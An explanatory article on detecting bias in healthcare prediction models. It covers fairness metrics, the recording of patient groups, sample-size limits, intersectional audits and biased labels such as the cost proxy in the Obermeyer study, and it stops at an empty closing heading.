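# Detecting Bias in Training Data and Model Outputs with Fairness Metrics: From Dataset to Deployment in Healthcare

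## What a bias audit measures, and at which stages

A bias audit checks whether a dataset or predictive model treats groups of people differently. The auditor groups patients by a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex, age or income, and compares the data and the model's behaviour across the groups. Fairness metrics express this comparison in numbers. Doctors and hospitals use predictive models to help decide who gets a scan, an operation or a place in a care programme, so a model that misses ill people more often in one group than in another can delay that group's treatment.

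### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error: predictions tend to miss in the same direction instead of scattering around the truth. In the social sense, bias means that a person or group is consistently disadvantaged. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) define the two separately in the glossary of *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. Either kind can occur without the other. A thermometer that reads half a degree high for everybody is statistically biased but need not disadvantage any group. A model can also predict a recorded outcome without systematic error and still harm a group, if the record understates how ill its members are. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use the term historical bias for a related problem that remains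 even with perfect measurement and sampling, because the data accurately describe an unequal world.

Other definitions of bias combine the error with its social effect. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a scoping review from 2026, defines bias as systematic errors or deviations "that may introduce or exacerbate healthcare disparities". *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, from 2025, includes disadvantage to groups in its definition. For an audit, it is safer to treat the error and its effect as two steps. A metric can show that a model misses more ill patients in one group than in another. Whether that gap is unjust depends on why it exists and what happens to the missed patients, and error counts don't include that information.

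Detecting bias is also separate from correcting it. *AI-driven healthcare*, a 2025 survey, sorts corrections by timing: developers can alter the data before training, add a fairness constraint during training, or adjust the model's outputs afterwards. Detection has to come first, because the size of a gap doesn't show its cause, and a remedy for the wrong cause doesn't work. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles among women, collects many more photographs of women, and sees its performance on them improve. Her colleague, whose model rates few women as suitable job candidates, tries the same remedy and sees no improvement. His model had learned from people's ratings of earlier candidates, and the additional ratings were biased in the same way.

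### From a patient's record to a flag

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease now or will develop a condition later. Developers train it on the records of past patients. Each record contains inputs, such as age, symptoms and blood results, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the model against the labels of patients whose records were not used in training. Because training and testing both rely on labels, a fault in the labels can go unnoticed at both stages.

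The model predicts a risk between 0 and 100% for each new patient. Clinicians set a decision threshold, and the model flags every patient whose predicted risk is at or above it.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the real case of the ADNEX model, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients, and a later study tested it on 894 other women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%.

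That figure involves a value judgement. Of ten women whose true risk is exactly 10%, about one has cancer, so a surgeon who performs the advanced operation on all ten accepts nine needless operations for one necessary one. In general, a threshold *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* needless interventions for each useful one, which is 19 at a threshold of 5% and 1.5 at 40%. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should rest on these medical trade-offs. They warn against the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises a statistical score, because such scores usually weight a missed cancer and a needless operation equally.

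### Counting right and wrong flags

Once a threshold is set, every patient falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. A true positive is an ill patient whom the model flags, and a false negative is an ill patient whom it does not flag. A false positive is a well patient whom the model flags, and a true negative is a well patient whom it does not flag. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX produced 414 true positives, 20 false negatives, 164 false positives and 296 true negatives. Five rates can be calculated from these counts by division.

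| Rate | Definition | ADNEX at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | share of the group that has the outcome | 434 of 894, or 49% |
| Selection rate | share of the group that the model flags | 578 of 894, or 65% |
| True-positive rate | share of people with the outcome whom the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| False-positive rate | share of people without the outcome whom the model flags | 164 of 460, or 36% |
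| Positive predictive value | share of flagged people who have the outcome | 414 of 578, or 72% |

Medical researchers usually call the true-positive rate sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. Specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate, and the false-negative rate is 100% minus the true-positive rate.

The true-positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, the 414 women with cancer whom the model flagged. The true-positive rate is the share of women with cancer whom the model flagged, so it can't be calculated on the day of the prediction, when nobody yet knows who has cancer. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who turn out to have cancer. A woman who has just heard that she is at high risk will want to know this figure, which is why Van Calster and colleagues consider it the more clinically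 relevant of the two. The true-positive rate is more useful to a health service that worries about missed cancers.

All these rates except prevalence move when the threshold moves. Calibration and AUROC do not, because they work on the predicted risks themselves.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model gives a risk of 20% to each of a hundred patients, about twenty of them should have the disease. Calibration is usually checked with a plot of observed frequency against predicted risk, where a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal, and the 894 women had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of their predicted risks. This consistent underestimate is bias in the statistical sense, but it does not show whether the error is larger for some groups of women than for others.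 To learn that, an auditor has to draw the plot for each group separately.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Statisticians call this ranking ability "discrimination", which is desirable and unrelated to discrimination against people, though papers sometimes use the word in both senses.

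A model can have a high AUROC even when its predicted risks are useless. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the order of the patients or the AUROC, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for recommending advanced surgery. An audit that compares groups only on AUROC could miss this kind of error in one group, so it needs to check calibration too.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and are small and round so that readers can check each step by hand. One model assesses two groups of 1,000 patients each, using the same threshold for both. For now, we assume that the labels in the patients' records correctly show who is ill.

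In group A, 200 patients are ill. The model flags 160 of them, and it also flags 80 of the 800 who are well.

| Group A | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In group B, 100 patients are ill. The model flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 who are well.

| Group B | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
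| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An auditor can calculate every threshold-based rate defined above from these eight inner counts, but calibration and AUROC require each patient's predicted risk.

### Where bias can enter

The tables describe a finished model, but unequal results in them may originate much earlier in its development. *Bias and Fairness Across the Healthcare AI Lifecycle* (Kocak, Ponsiglione et al., 2026) divides the life of a medical model into six stages, from formulating the problem to monitoring after release. Combining deployment and monitoring leaves five stages: the choice of problem and label, data collection, training, evaluation and deployment.

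Bias can enter before a dataset exists, when developers decide what the model should predict. The outcome that matters is often hard to record, so they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites the commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, which used the cost of care in place of the need for care. An auditor can test a proxy by comparing it with a more direct measure of illness in each group.

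Data collection determines whom the model learns from. Most genetic data come from people of European ancestry, as Gao and colleagues note, and risk scores built on such data are often less accurate for everyone else. The auditor can't compute a true-positive rate at this stage because no model exists yet, but can count how many patients each group contributes, how many of them have the outcome, and how many of their measurements are missing. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a perfectly representative sample may leave a model unreliable for a group that makes up only 5% of the population, because there are few examples to learn from.

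Training can also introduce problems, mainly when one model has to serve groups in whom the same measurement means different things. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes whose levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single model that uses it to predict complications may suit no group well, even if all are equally represented in the data. Adding race or ethnicity to the inputs might help, but it can also make predictions worse for some groups. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a 2026 study of emergency patients, the true-positive rate fell for Black and Hispanic patients when race was included, so the model became more likely to underestimate their need for a hospital bed. Because neither including nor omitting these inputs is safe by default, developers have to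 train the model both ways and compare the results by group.

At the evaluation stage, a model may pass because nobody checked its performance for each group. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) examined 545 validation studies of radiology products already on the market. Only 77 reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for groups by sex, age or race. They also calculated how much worse a product could perform for one group than its overall figure suggests. If a product finds 84% of cases and women make up 47% of the cases, the 16% it misses could all be women. It would then miss 0.16/0.47, or 34%, of the women with disease, and its true-positive rate for women would be 66%. This is the worst case consistent with the overall 84%, and it is not evidence that any product performs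 this badly.

In deployment, clinicians may follow the model's advice, ignore it or misread it. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, ran a simulated remote clinic in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, before and after seeing a model's suggestion. The model was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. With its help, the primary-care doctors' leading diagnosis for the eight main diseases was right in 22% of cases, up from 13%, but the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin widened by five percentage points. The gap did not widen significantly among the dermatologists. The researchers suggest that primary-care doctors know less about which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin, and so make poorer use of a suggestion there. An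 audit of the model alone would have missed this disparity, which arose from how doctors used its suggestions.

Research attention is uneven across these stages. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications and classified every source of bias they described. Unrepresentative data accounted for 38% of the instances, algorithm design for 21%, labels for 19%, deployment for 12% and evaluation for 10%. These percentages reflect what researchers chose to report, so a stage that few of them examine will have a low percentage even if much of the harm begins there. Deployment may well be such a stage, because only 7 of the 87 publications described monitoring fairness after a model had gone into use.

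## Choosing the patient groups and enough patients to compare them

Before an auditor can fill in tables like those for groups A and B, someone has to decide who belongs in which group. Auditors mostly use the categories the hospital has recorded, which are less reliable than they look. They also need enough patients in each group, especially ill ones, because a true-positive rate based on five ill patients is very imprecise. Dividing patients into finer groups makes this harder, because each group then has fewer patients.

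### Which attributes, and how fine a division

Anti-discrimination law is the usual starting point for choosing sensitive attributes, but Matos and colleagues note that protected characteristics differ between regions. They add that in medicine some of these attributes reflect biological differences that legitimately affect risk. For example, a heart-attack model should flag more 80-year-olds than 30-year-olds, so unequal selection rates by age are not in themselves a warning sign, though a lower true-positive rate among older patients might be. Knowing how an attribute leads to harm is a better reason to include it than its legal status. If patients with poor insurance get fewer tests, for instance, insurance should be included.

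The auditor then has to decide how narrowly to define each group. A US hospital form may put Indian, Chinese and Korean patients together as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients as among Chinese patients. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 visits to one Boston emergency department to examine how much such broad categories hide. They compared how well models predicted admission, critical illness and return visits across 4 broad groups and 26 narrow ones. For 9 of 12 combinations of outcome and metric, performance varied more among the narrow groups inside a broad group than among the broad groups. Small groups produce noisier figures, which alone could have created this pattern, but it remained when the researchers cut the broad groups down to the same average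 size as the narrow ones. Brazilian patients, whom the coding scheme places under "White", needed admission less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed a larger share of those who did need it. However, only about a fifth of the patients had given a narrow group, and other hospitals may have different gaps.

Training with the narrowest group labels isn't always best. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), models trained with the narrowest racial labels did not always have the smallest gaps between those narrow groups, possibly because the models overfitted the smallest groups. The study still measured the gaps at the narrowest level, and an auditor can do the same whatever labels the developers used.

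Some important patient groups are not defined by any recorded attribute. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to search for such groups in the data of a model that detects an enlarged heart. Across the 15 groups it found, the true-positive rate ranged from 10% to 98%, a wider spread than among groups defined by recorded attributes. In one group, the model flagged nearly every patient, whether or not they had the condition. A search for gaps will always find some by chance, so an auditor should confirm them on patients whose data was not used in the search.

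### When the record is wrong or empty

To measure recording errors, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the US primary-care records of 5.86 million patients to the race and ethnicity that the same people, or someone in their household, had given the Census Bureau. The health record had no race and ethnicity entry for 19.3% of patients. Where both sources had an entry, they disagreed 8.0% of the time.

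Both problems affected some groups more than others. Race and ethnicity were missing for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Of some 127,000 people listed as multiracial in the health record or the census, only 640 were listed that way in both. The practices' forms probably explain much of this mismatch. Most of the patients with a single race in the health record and several in the census came from large practices that recorded no multiracial patients, which suggests that those practices allowed only one answer.

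Such errors can change a conclusion. When race came from health records, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Pacific Islander patients than among White patients (95% interval −0.3 to 3.0). When it came from census entries, the gap was 5.5 points (3.0 to 7.9). Part of the change came from White patients with no race entry in the health record, of whom only 7.1% had diabetes, so dropping patients whose race is missing can change the measured gap. Ouyang and colleagues don't treat the census as the truth either. 5.1% of people had different answers in two Census Bureau surveys with similar questions. Self-report is still the best standard available, but a person's answer can change with time and setting.

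The category "other" can do more harm than an empty field because it looks like valid data. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents in Michigan to state their child's race and compared the replies with the child's record. Depending on the health system, only 24% to 36% of children recorded as "other" had parents who chose that category. In one system, parents described 265 children as Black, but the records listed 38 of them as "other" and had no entry for another 22. An audit that excludes both categories would lose 23% of the Black children. Among adults, *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* reports that only 3% of serving and retired personnel recorded as "other" described themselves that way.

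Freed and colleagues also concluded that more categories bring more errors. Records matched the parents' exact answers in 41% to 78% of cases, and in 79% to 88% once the researchers had merged the categories into five or six. This is compatible with the case for narrow groups. Staff who fill in the form by looking at the patient will make more errors with 49 options than with 6. If patients choose for themselves, narrow categories are more useful because the auditor can merge them later but can't split broad ones.

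Recording patients in the wrong group usually makes the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a model flags 80% of the ill patients in one group and 60% in another, but a quarter of the ill patients listed in the second group really belong to the first. The measured rate for the second group is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80%, or 65%, and a gap of 20 points looks like 15. This calculation assumes that the model performs equally well on the misrecorded patients and on the rest of their true group. If it does not, misrecording can also make the gap look larger.

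### Guessing race from names and addresses

Where race is missing, US researchers often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts from the racial make-up of everyone with the patient's surname and adjusts it for the patient's neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

For example, suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and a Black American is twice as likely as a White American to live in the patient's area. The weights are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the probability that the patient is Black is 1.2/1.6, or 75%. The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within a racial group, which isn't true when relatives share a name and live near each other.

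Accuracy depends heavily on the group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) cites AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest US groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61, not far above chance, for American Indian and Alaska Native people.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. It classed 32% of the Black voters as White. Average car-insurance premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters by stated race, but $3.42 higher by guessed race. Mixing the groups through misclassification would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71. The gap widened instead because both the guesses and the premiums depend on neighbourhood. A clinical audit runs the same risk wherever neighbourhood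 affects both the guess and the model's errors.

Wastvedt and colleagues prefer to keep the probabilities instead of assigning each patient to the most likely group. The patient in the example would count as 0.75 of a Black patient and 0.25 of a White one. The remaining bias in an estimated false-negative rate depends on the average error in these probabilities among ill patients the model missed and among ill patients it flagged. The auditor can't observe either error, so Wastvedt and colleagues assume a range of errors and report the resulting range of rates.

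They tried this on an osteoporosis model for women on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. When they assumed that errors in guessing race were unrelated to the model's own errors, some differences in false-positive rates remained even when the errors in guessing race were large. When they assumed the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and the group shares were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. A larger sample would not have solved this problem, because it reduces random error but not bias.

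### Gaps at the intersection of two attributes

An intersectional group is defined by a combination of attributes, such as Black women or older men on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Separate checks by race and by sex can completely miss a gap between such groups. For example, a model might flag 60% of ill Black women and ill White men, but 90% of ill Black men and ill White women. If the four groups have equal numbers of ill patients, the true-positive rate is 75% for Black patients, White patients, women and men alike.

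Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, found a partial version of this pattern in real data. They tested FairLogue, their software for intersectional audits, on data from All of Us, a US research programme that recruits people whom medical studies have often left out. Their model used 56 items from health records to predict which patients would have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. Of the 3,880 participants, 726 had the surgery. The researchers held out a fifth of the data for testing.

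| Group in the test data | Patients | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 300 | 69% |
| White | 485 | 61% |
| Women | 433 | 72% |
| Men | 402 | 56% |
| Black women | 170 | 66% |
| Black men | 130 | 72% |
| White women | 238 | 78% |
| White men | 247 | 45% |

The gap is 8 points by race, 17 by gender (before rounding) and 33 between the best and worst of the four combined groups. The model did much better for women than men among White patients but slightly better for men among Black patients, so averaging hides the 33-point gap. The size of that gap is uncertain. If surgery was as common in each group as in the whole cohort, the two rates for White patients are based on about 45 operations each, and the 95% interval for their difference is roughly 14 to 52 points.

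Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, divided patients more finely. They predicted deaths in intensive care using MIMIC-IV, a database from the same Boston hospital that Movva and colleagues studied. The test data included 4,400 stays and 494 deaths. Combining five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance produced 30 groups, with a median of 45.5 patients and 5 deaths per group. The researchers calculated the subgroup results after retraining the model's final layers on equal numbers from every group.

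The true-positive rate was 80.5% for Black patients as a whole, 94% for Black women on Medicare, and 40% for Black women in the "other" insurance category. The large gap between the two groups of women is based on few deaths, since the model flagged 17 of 18 in the first group and 2 of 5 in the second. One more correct flag in the second group would have raised its rate from 40% to 60%.

The false-positive rates are firmer evidence because far more patients survived than died. Among patients in the "other" ethnic category, the overall false-positive rate was 28%, but it ranged from 21% to 37% across four combined groups with at least 90 survivors each. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is about 16 ± 13 points. Among White patients, true-positive rates in the four largest groups ranged from 68% to 78%, a difference of 10 ± 16 points (approximately) that could easily be due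 to chance.

### How many patients a comparison needs

In the two-group example, the model flagged 160 of 200 ill patients in group A and 80 of 100 in group B. Both true-positive rates are 80%, so the observed difference is zero. But these patients are a sample, and another sample would have produced slightly different rates. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.049

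and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or ± 9.6 points. If auditors repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. The data therefore fit a model that works equally well for both groups, and also one that misses nine more of every hundred ill patients in group B. The formula assumes that patients are independent of one another, so an auditor shouldn't count five visits by one person as five patients.

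Power is the probability that a study detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. To detect true-positive rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

ill patients. For 80% against 75% the answer is about 1,090. Where prevalence is 10%, as in group B, finding that many takes some 10,900 patients in the group. The example has 1,000, and its power to detect a five-point gap is only about 16%.

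Real audits also have too few patients. In *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an auditing procedure for clinical risk models, simulations gave 73% power to detect a five-point gap with 8,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median was 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The shortage is worse when groups are defined by more than one attribute. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which concerns equally good models that disagree about the same patient, found enough power in 75% of groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

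The simple interval is also unreliable in very small groups. In the MIMIC-IV study, the model flagged all five deaths among Hispanic women in the "other" insurance category. The formula gives 100% ± 0, but five patients are too few for such certainty. Al Noman and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which allows for the uncertainty in rates near 0% and 100%. It runs from 57% to 100% for five out of five, and from 12% to 77% for the two out of five among Black women.

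For metrics without a simple formula, such as AUROC, auditors often use the bootstrap. A computer randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the test patients, putting each one back before the next draw. It recalculates the metric and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap assumes that the test patients represent the population the model will serve, and it can't supply cases that the sample lacks. If a sample contains five flags and all are correct, the flags in every resample will also be 100% correct. The bootstrap also treats the model as fixed. To include the uncertainty from training, Movva and colleagues trained and tested their models on 1,000 different random splits of the data.

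### Many comparisons and very small groups

An auditor who tests 30 groups at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the model is equally good for all of them and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 30 is run at the 0.17% level. The correction works however the tests are related, but only if the auditor counts every comparison, including those left out of the report. It also reduces power, so the auditor needs about 2,200 ill patients per group instead of 1,090. Fixing a short list of comparisons before anyone sees the results avoids much of that increase.

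Hierarchical models estimate the rate in a small group using data from the other groups as well. The model estimates how much the groups vary and pulls each group's rate towards the overall rate, most strongly for groups with few patients. Suppose the overall true-positive rate is 80% and, given the variation between groups, the model gives that rate the weight of 20 patients. If 2 of the 5 patients with the condition in a group were flagged, the group's raw rate is 40%, but its estimate is (2 + 16)/(5 + 20), or 72%. A group with 40 of 100 flagged has the same raw rate, but its estimate is (40 + 16)/(100 + 20), or 47%.

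Pooled estimates are steadier, and on average closer to the truth, if the auditor has no reason to expect any one group to differ from the rest. Fairness auditors often do have such a reason. If the model fails a small group, pooling makes the failure look milder. A more careful version pulls the estimate for Black women, for example, towards the rate that race and sex separately predict, but it still shrinks any difference specific to the combination, which is what an intersectional audit is meant to detect. Auditors should therefore show the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

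Borrowing data from outside the study requires a similar assumption. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) supplemented its audit of a COVID-19 risk model with the records of 8,449 other patients in the same health system. The added records allowed separate estimates for smaller racial groups, but the sample was still too small to divide patients by both race and Hispanic ethnicity.

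### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A significance test assumes that two groups have the same rate and rejects that assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. Small samples rarely provide enough evidence to reject it, so a badly unequal model can pass a small audit, and this becomes more likely as the number of patients falls. Matos and colleagues found that studies rarely report uncertainty intervals for fairness metrics, so readers can't tell whether a difference of zero is a precise estimate or comes from too little data to be informative.

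To support a claim of equality, the auditor has to choose the largest clinically acceptable gap in advance, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of five points, the two-group example fails because its interval reaches 9.6 points in each direction. Even if the observed difference were again zero, the auditor would need about 490 ill patients in each group to narrow the interval to ± 5 points.

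More elaborate tests have the same weakness. FairLogue can shuffle patients' group labels at random and compare the gaps in the real data with those after shuffling. In the glaucoma study, the resulting "u-values" were close to zero, meaning that the gaps were no larger than chance could produce once the model had accounted for patients' other characteristics. Souligne and Subbian warn against reading this as proof of fairness. When group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, u-values tend towards zero regardless of how the model performs. The 33-point gap in true-positive rates still needs an explanation.

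## Checking whether labels and measurements mean the same in every group

An audit can miss bias if the label is distorted, even with accurate group records and thousands of patients. A model can match a distorted label equally well in every group and pass every test scored against it, so auditors should check the label before they calculate any performance metric.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

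*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. Without using race as an input, the algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending in the next year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs.

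Outside researchers rarely see the inputs, scores and label of a commercial algorithm together, but here they had all three for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of risk forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI improve health without perpetuating bias* that follow-up work found many other health systems using the algorithm in much the same way.

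The algorithm looked fair when judged against its own label, cost. In the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059, and costs were also similar at lower scores. Comparing selection rates would even have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile.

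The researchers then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

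The two findings are consistent because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) re-analysed these cost labels in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, and call the problem "performance-invariant bias" because the performance metrics are equal across groups.

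### Changing the label

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They tested each model on the third of the data they had kept out of training.

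| Label the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It also reduced that group's share of spending from 16.5% to 12.1%, so a developer who judged the models on cost would have picked the most biased one.

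The same paper also reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation rather than a relabelled model. The simulation replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used data on illness from the patients' records, whereas a real model has to predict illness.

There were reasons to use cost as the label. The programmes aim partly to save money, and an industry comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms had judged them all on how well they predicted cost. However, Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration and don't reduce costs overall. That makes avoidable cost or illness the better label, assuming that the sickest patients also benefit most.

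The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. In this group, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, the new label was still experimental, and the teams hoped to include it in a later version of the product.

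Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient". In June 2026, he discussed the industry's progress in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, which stressed how much an AI system's fairness depends on the context of its data. Other accounts, such as Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), suggest that checking remains patchy. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) argues that US health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, while federal requirements are narrowing.

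### Diagnoses that depend on a test

A diagnosis usually enters the record only if a patient sees a doctor who orders a test, so it can be a biased label even though it seems safer than cost. Ill people who were never tested are labeled healthy. If doctors test one group less readily, the data will show less disease in that group, and a model trained on the data will predict lower risks for it.

An invented example shows why true-positive rates don't reveal this. Groups C and D each contain 200 ill patients. Doctors test 180 of them in group C but only 120 in group D, and the test is always right. The model flags 80% of the ill patients who were tested but only 25% of those who weren't, because the untested patients' records resemble those of patients whom doctors consider well.

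| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with a test, and so a diagnosis | 180 | 120 |
| Of these, flagged | 144 | 96 |
| Ill patients without a test | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 5 | 20 |
| True-positive rate according to the records | 144/180 = 80% | 96/120 = 80% |
| True-positive rate among all ill patients | 149/200 = 74.5% | 116/200 = 58% |

The audit shows no gap, but the real gap is 16.5 points. It also counts 20 untested patients in group D as false positives, although the model flagged them correctly. Correctly identifying patients whom doctors had missed therefore lowers the model's measured performance.

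This problem is hard to recognise in practice. In the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients (1.9 against 1.2 on average) but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 against 4.9), so doctors had fewer routine chances to find something new. The records listed an underactive thyroid for 9% of White patients and 5% of Black patients. The symptoms are vague and doctors diagnose the condition with a blood test, so the diagnosis codes alone can't show whether Black patients had the condition less often, were tested for it less often, or both.

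An auditor can look for selective testing by comparing how often doctors tested patients with similar symptoms in each group. The auditor can also follow the untested patients for later events that are recorded whether or not anyone ordered the test, such as emergency admissions or deaths. If untested patients in one group have more of these events, the original label probably missed more illness in that group.

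### Labels that copy earlier decisions

Some models are trained to predict what a clinician did, such as referring a patient or admitting one to intensive care. These labels treat the clinician's decision as the right answer. In the care-management programme, doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions after seeing the algorithm's results, so those decisions can be used to measure any bias a model would have learned from such labels.

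Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with the same scores, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the algorithm's bias, although they could see information from the patients' records. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, for example by excluding nursing-home residents, so the figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone.

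A developer who trained the next model on these enrolments would pass the first algorithm's bias on to it. The new model would score well by reproducing the 19.2%, and if it failed to flag a sicker Black patient whom the doctors had left out, the audit would count that as correct.

### Instruments and formulas

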